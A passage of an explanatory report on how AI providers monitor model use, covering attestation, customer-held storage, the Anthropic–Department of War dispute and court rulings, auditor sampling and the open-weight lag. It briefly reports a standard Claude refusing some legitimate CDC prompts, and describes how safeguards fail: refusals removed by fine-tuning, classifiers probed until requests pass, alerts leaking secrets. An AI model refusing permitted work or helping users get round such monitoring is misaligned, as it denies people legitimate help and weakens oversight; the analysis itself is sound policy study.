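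The text also has to reach Claude, which runs on servers that the customer doesn't control. Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent, said in Anthropic's announcement that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side", but this can't be literally true. EFS and PSP restrict what the provider keeps and who can read it later.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Confidential computing could protect the text during processing. A program runs in an isolated part of the hardware, and the chip encrypts the program's memory so that the server's operators can't read it. OpenAI began a closed test of this approach, called Private Inference, in November 2026. Apple uses something similar for Siri requests it processes in the cloud.

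The customer still needs to know which program is running, and remote attestation can establish that:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's key system checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program the customer has approved.
4. If they match, the key system releases the key that decrypts the customer's data.

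If a provider secretly replaced the monitoring program with one that copied conversations to its staff, the hash would change and the customer's system would refuse to release the key. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policies alone. He leads the team that builds OpenAI's privacy infrastructure, so he has a stake in the idea. But his argument is sound as far as it goes, because a customer can check a hash but would have to trust the people who promised not to look.

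Attestation proves that a particular program is running on a genuine chip, but not that the program is harmless, so someone the customer trusts has to examine the code. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation can't show that a classifier is accurate or that a flagged user did anything wrong.

The alerts that the program sends out could also leak information. If each alert has one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity, there are 40 possible alerts, and each can carry at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. A thousand alerts could then carry about 5,300 bits, enough for roughly 660 characters of ordinary text, so such a narrow signal is a poor way to smuggle out documents. But if the provider chose a category badly, a single alert could reveal a valuable secret. For example, an alert from an investment bank would do so if the classifier flagged every conversation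 about buying a certain company.

Customers could prevent this by approving each version of the classifiers and using attestation to enforce their approval. But providers have to update classifiers often, as attackers change their wording, and have good reasons not to publish them, because an attacker with a copy could test requests until one got through. An independent auditor could inspect each version in confidence and publish only its hash. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, and an urgent update would have to wait for the inspection. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

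OpenAI's August announcement doesn't say that PSP uses confidential computing or attestation. Gogia thought the architecture could work and that the difficulty was verifying it.

### Objections to central monitoring

Companies' prompts contain source code, merger plans and unpublished research. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and never will, and OpenAI makes a similar promise for data sent to its API. But both providers also sell programming and security tools, and a customer that competes with them in those markets may not want them to hold its work, even if no model is trained on it.

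Stored data can also leak. If one provider keeps 30 days of conversations for thousands of organisations, a thief could get all of them at once. With EFS, the thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately or take over the monitoring software that can read them all. However, customers don't always protect data well, as the exposed API keys in the Storm-2139 case showed. A large provider may protect data better than a small firm can, but a breach there would affect many more people.

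Courts and governments can demand stored data, and a provider's promise to delete it doesn't override the law. If the text is in the customer's storage, the provider has no copy to hand over, so an investigator would normally have to approach the customer, who would then know about the demand and could challenge it. But a provider under PSP still has a list of customers that triggered alerts, with categories and severity, which a government might want. A government might also order the provider to look for something new, such as conversations about a protest. Keeping the text in the customer's storage doesn't protect against such an order unless the customer can see what the software looks for.

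Customer-held storage would also make some legitimate demands harder to meet. If a regulator were investigating a case like Tumbler Ridge that involved a business account under PSP, OpenAI would have only an alert, while the customer would have the conversations if it hadn't deleted them. Gogia notes that OpenAI doesn't present PSP as a forensic record, and he thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to customers.

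Another objection is that a provider that stores conversations has too much power over its users, because it decides what they may do and also learns a great deal about them. Shevlane replied to the complaint about centralised control that publishing a model gives nobody a say over how others use it. That may be right about control, but it doesn't address the objection to being watched, since no provider sees the prompts of someone who runs a downloaded model.

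PSP and EFS limit what the provider's employees can see, but they let the provider decide what its software flags. Shevlane's proposal that governments or independent bodies set standards for access is more helpful here. Such a body could decide which kinds of misuse a monitor may search for, inspect the classifiers, and hear appeals from customers who don't want to show their records to the provider.

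The designs also do less for individuals than for organisations. If a bank employee asks a model about an illness and a classifier wrongly flags the conversation, PSP and EFS keep the text from the provider but send the alert to the employer. Many people would rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation than have their employer alerted. People who pay for their own accounts don't get the protection that organisations do. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that PSP doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, to which ZDR has never applied.

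## Deployment where the provider cannot see use

Under the newest designs for business customers, the provider's employees can't read a customer's text, but the provider's software still reads it. No such software reports back to the provider when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, or when a model runs on a customer's own network, such as a classified military network, where the records stay with the customer.

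The provider is much better placed in the second setting because it knows its customer, whereas a developer that publishes weights may never learn who uses them. The provider can investigate the customer, negotiate a contract and decide which version of the model to supply.

### Which controls survive

| Control | Downloadable weights | Customer's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Vanishes: anyone who has the file can pass it on | Survives for the organisation, which then chooses its own users |
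| Licence terms | Weaken: they still apply, but the developer rarely knows who broke them | Weaken: the provider knows whom to sue but can't see a breach |
| Trained refusals | Weaken: users can remove them by fine-tuning | Survive, unless the customer retrains the model |
| Classifiers | Vanish: users can run the model without them | Weaken: they can run beside the model, but the customer may control them and keep the results |
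| Rate limits | Vanish: only the user's hardware limits the number of requests | Weaken: the customer or its host sets them |
| Bans | Vanish: the developer can't disable a copy | Weaken: the provider can drop the organisation but can't block one employee |
| Withdrawing a capability | Vanishes: old copies keep working | Weakens: the provider can supply another version, but the customer has to install it |

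Trained refusals survive deployment better than most other controls because they are part of the model's weights. They are a poor defence against people willing to retrain the model or find a copy that someone else has retrained. CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites, used uncensored versions of Llama 3, for example. A customer on a private network may be unable to retrain its model if a partner company runs the servers, or unwilling if its contract forbids it.

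The power to withdraw a capability matters most when the developer has made a mistake. Suppose a developer discovers a month after release that its model can help design a dangerous virus. If the developer hosts the model, it can block those requests the same day. If the model runs on a drug company's network, the developer can ask the company to install a safer version, and the company will probably agree because it wants support and future models. If the weights are public, the developer can stop distributing them, but every existing copy will still have the capability.

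### A promise, a blanket refusal or no service

A customer can promise to follow a rule about use even when the provider can't enforce it. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude under such rules. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the rules prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but were "a purely contractual limit". Such a promise has some value, because government lawyers may take it seriously and an official ordered to break it can point to the contract. But if the official obeyed the order anyway, Anthropic would probably not find out.

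The provider can instead make the model refuse everyone, but this also stops people with good reasons to ask. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The court's order doesn't describe the prompts, but they may well have been about dangerous microbes. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work, which it could do because the CDC was a known customer. If a published model had the same refusals, an honest researcher would have to remove them herself, using the same method a dishonest one would use.

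The provider's last option is to refuse to serve the customer, or to refuse only in that setting. OpenAI at first stayed out of classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready. It still doesn't put its models on edge devices (computers at the place of use, such as one inside a drone) because someone might use the models in autonomous lethal weapons. This also denies the models to an army medic who needs help somewhere without a connection.

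### What Anthropic could see

In March 2025, the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company trained these models to handle classified material that ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to work with.

Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much weaker safeguard that gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene. Anthropic can't see these scores or the department's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the department is using it. In its brief, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could influence the department's use of a model "only prior to operational deployment".

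Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to play down its control because the government was accusing it of having too much. But the government didn't rebut the evidence and dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models.

Anthropic was therefore insisting on two limits without being able to check compliance with either. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The second argument depends much less on seeing how Claude is used. A manufacturer can know that its product is unsafe for a certain job without watching anyone do that job, and Anthropic had trained and tested Claude.

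### What OpenAI kept for itself

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on 27 February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses of the company's technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

OpenAI serves the department only from the cloud, where it runs its own safety systems, including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the department, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

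Cloud-only hosting was meant to let OpenAI check requests as they arrive, which Anthropic could not do. OpenAI also argues that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the device. The argument is good for a drone that must work when an enemy jams its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in the cloud could choose a target and send the coordinates. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing such weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

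Cleared staff could supply context that a classifier lacks. A classifier might flag a request to match a list of names with phone locations, and a cleared researcher could then ask whether the names belonged to Americans and whether a court had approved the search. OpenAI doesn't explain how much of the department's traffic these researchers can read or whether they can stop a task, so being "in the loop" could mean anything from reviewing every flagged prompt to attending a monthly meeting.

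OpenAI's claim that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the department respects the limits is too strong for surveillance. An analyst could use the model to draw up a list of people and then track them with other software, and OpenAI would have a record of only the list. If OpenAI discovered a breach, the remedy it mentions is to terminate the contract.

On 2 March OpenAI announced extra terms that forbid deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the department buys from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. OpenAI should find that exclusion much easier to enforce than the surveillance ban, because it depends on who the user is. The ban covers only deliberate surveillance, so even with a full record of use OpenAI would have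 to judge what an analyst intended.

In a memo to employees that leaked to the press, Amodei reportedly called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had written the memo within hours of the government's announcements, and Anthropic published his apology for it on 5 March. His criticism is plausible for any limit that depends on what a model is used for, but Anthropic's own contract left it even less able than OpenAI to detect a violation.

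### What the department objected to

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Amodei that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of government technology.

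The department's reasons are in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He made several complaints:

- Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.
- Its terms restricted the department more than the law did.
- It wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- Its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

The first complaint doesn't fit the evidence, since Anthropic had no way to access a deployed model. The third is more serious if Michael's account is right. He later declared that Anthropic's leaders said in a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can't wait for that approval. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over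 operations beyond its usage policy.

The second complaint was the main disagreement. Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Thayer (2026) made a more practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position. He wrote that operations become uncertain when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

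Anthropic replied in its March statement that it had never tried to take part in operational decisions, and described its two exceptions as "high-level usage areas". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if the terms didn't suit it. In its brief, Anthropic pointed out that a saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly. That is a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it doesn't settle who should decide what the military may do with a model.

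OpenAI kept much more technical control than Anthropic had, but the department still signed its contract. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a claim that these terms were the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI said it didn't know why Anthropic hadn't reached the same deal. The department could evidently tolerate a provider that watches some of its use. It seems to have objected more to a provider that set limits beyond the law, since OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and ties most of its limits to existing rules. Judge Lin gave another explanation, that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public.

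### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that he had broken the first law and that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Both laws cover sabotage, but the first adds that an adversary might "otherwise subvert" a system, while the second adds "otherwise manipulate", a difference that turned out to matter. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without intending any harm.

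Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing national security work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing in her dissent that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

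Katsas's fear is more realistic than Michael's, because Anthropic decides how each new version of Claude behaves. The department and its cloud suppliers test every version before they approve it, which should catch an obvious refusal but could miss one that appears only in an unusual situation. But the ruling puts providers in a difficult position. A trained refusal is the technical control that keeps working best on a network the provider can't see, and the department may now treat it as a reason to exclude the company.

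Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using the products.

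### Substitutes for seeing

A provider that can't see how a customer uses its model could ask the customer to report its own violations. American arms exporters often report theirs, partly because doing so can reduce the penalty. An AI provider could offer the same leniency, but a customer has little reason to report a violation that the provider is unlikely to discover. A military customer may also have to keep the relevant facts secret.

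Even an informal question about use can be held against a provider. Michael's complaint about an operation referred to a remark an Anthropic executive made to one of the department's software suppliers. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the morality of the operation or something else. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, but Michael still cited the episode as one reason to treat Anthropic as a national security threat.

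An outside auditor with the right clearances would be less provocative and could read the customer's records. If a share v of sessions breaks the rules and the auditor reads n sessions at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If one session in 1,000 breaks the rules, an auditor who reads 500 sessions has a 39% chance of finding a violation and needs to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Reading 3,000 sessions at five minutes each takes 250 hours. If one session in 100,000 breaks the rules, the auditor needs to read about 300,000, which is impractical.

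The auditor could do much better by starting with the sessions that look worst. Claude Gov already produces risk scores, so a government inspector could read the highest-scoring prompts and tell Anthropic only whether any broke the contract. This seems to be the most practical substitute for a classified network. It depends on the inspector being independent of the officials who use the model, and on the customer not choosing which records the inspector sees. The department's pre-approval tests can't replace this inspection because they show how the model behaves, not what people later do with it.

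Remote attestation, which would let the provider check what a customer's machine is running, could also help. The provider could encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that proves it is running an approved classifier beside the model. This would restore classifiers and rate limits, and the machine could report how many requests it blocked without revealing their text. Attestation couldn't show what anyone did with an answer, and a customer with the hardware on site has more opportunity to tamper with it.

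If the key expires and the provider has to renew it, the provider can also stop the model by not renewing it. Michael feared this power, and a military customer would be foolish to accept it without a guarantee that the model would keep working during an operation. Attestation is useless for downloadable weights once one unencrypted copy is circulating.

Public incident reports don't require the user's cooperation. A victim, a journalist or a security company can describe an attack, and the developer can look for signs that its model was involved. But text rarely identifies the model that produced it, and people under secret surveillance may never know about it. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the department's large AI suppliers. A supplier in Anthropic's position couldn't report misuse it hadn't seen, though it could report faults it found in its model.

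### When users can switch

Open-weight models also limit what a provider can achieve by monitoring the models it does host. In Musser's calculation, monitoring could never cost a propagandist more than switching to an open model would. How much that matters depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models lag by four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. If these estimates are right, a provider that restricts a new ability can keep it for less than a year from people who refuse monitoring.

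Defenders can still use those months to fix flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and vetted defenders fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. About 410 would be left after four months, the low estimate for cyber abilities, and 210 after seven, the high estimate. An attacker with an open model would therefore have about half as many flaws to exploit if the high estimate is right. Slow vetting reduces the benefit, since a defender who has to wait six weeks for approval loses about a third of a four-month lead.

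After that, monitoring mainly affects people who need the newest abilities, can't run a large model themselves or don't think about the risk of getting caught, and there may be many of them. The operators of GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage, and romance scammers asked ChatGPT for tax advice, even though the providers could monitor them. Measuring the lag in months also hides differences between tasks. An open model that writes propaganda as well as a hosted one may be much worse at a long break-in that requires hundreds of correct steps.

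Monitoring may lengthen the lag between open and closed models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all of which publish open-weight models, of using false accounts to train on Claude's outputs. If such training helps open models catch up, a provider that detects it can keep its lead longer. Neither estimate of the lag measures this effect.

Stricter monitoring can also reduce what providers know. If it pushes careful attackers to open models, no provider will have records of their prompts, and the attackers described in threat reports will increasingly be careless ones. A fall in detected attacks could then mean that misuse had declined or that it had moved to open models.

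### The case for open weights

Privacy is one of the best arguments for publishing weights. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to trust a provider's promise about data retention, and no provider's classifier can flag a patient's photograph for a stranger to review. Zero data retention offers nearly the same privacy, but the provider has to keep approving it. The advantage of open models is smaller for the many users who will pay another company to host them, because that company can see their prompts.

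Open weights also allow independent scrutiny. Researchers can examine a published model's internal workings, repeat one another's tests, and keep testing the same version after its developer has moved to a newer one. With a hosted model, they depend on the access the provider grants and on reports whose evidence they often can't check. However, having the weights doesn't let researchers see how other people use the model. For example, they can't count how many people ask it for a phishing email, even though they can measure how readily it writes one.

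Users of open models also keep access if a company changes its rules or misjudges a user. The security researcher whom OpenAI rejected after a successful identity check could have run an open model the same day. The department's complaint about suppliers with a veto is also an argument for open weights, since no company can take away a model that the department has already downloaded and has the right to use.

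A model doesn't have to be the most capable one available to provide these benefits, but the harm from its misuse depends heavily on what it adds to existing tools. The case for publishing is therefore strongest when a model adds little to what other open models can already do. Publishing a model that is months ahead of them in cyber abilities would give attackers those abilities at once, and the developer could not take them back while defenders caught up.
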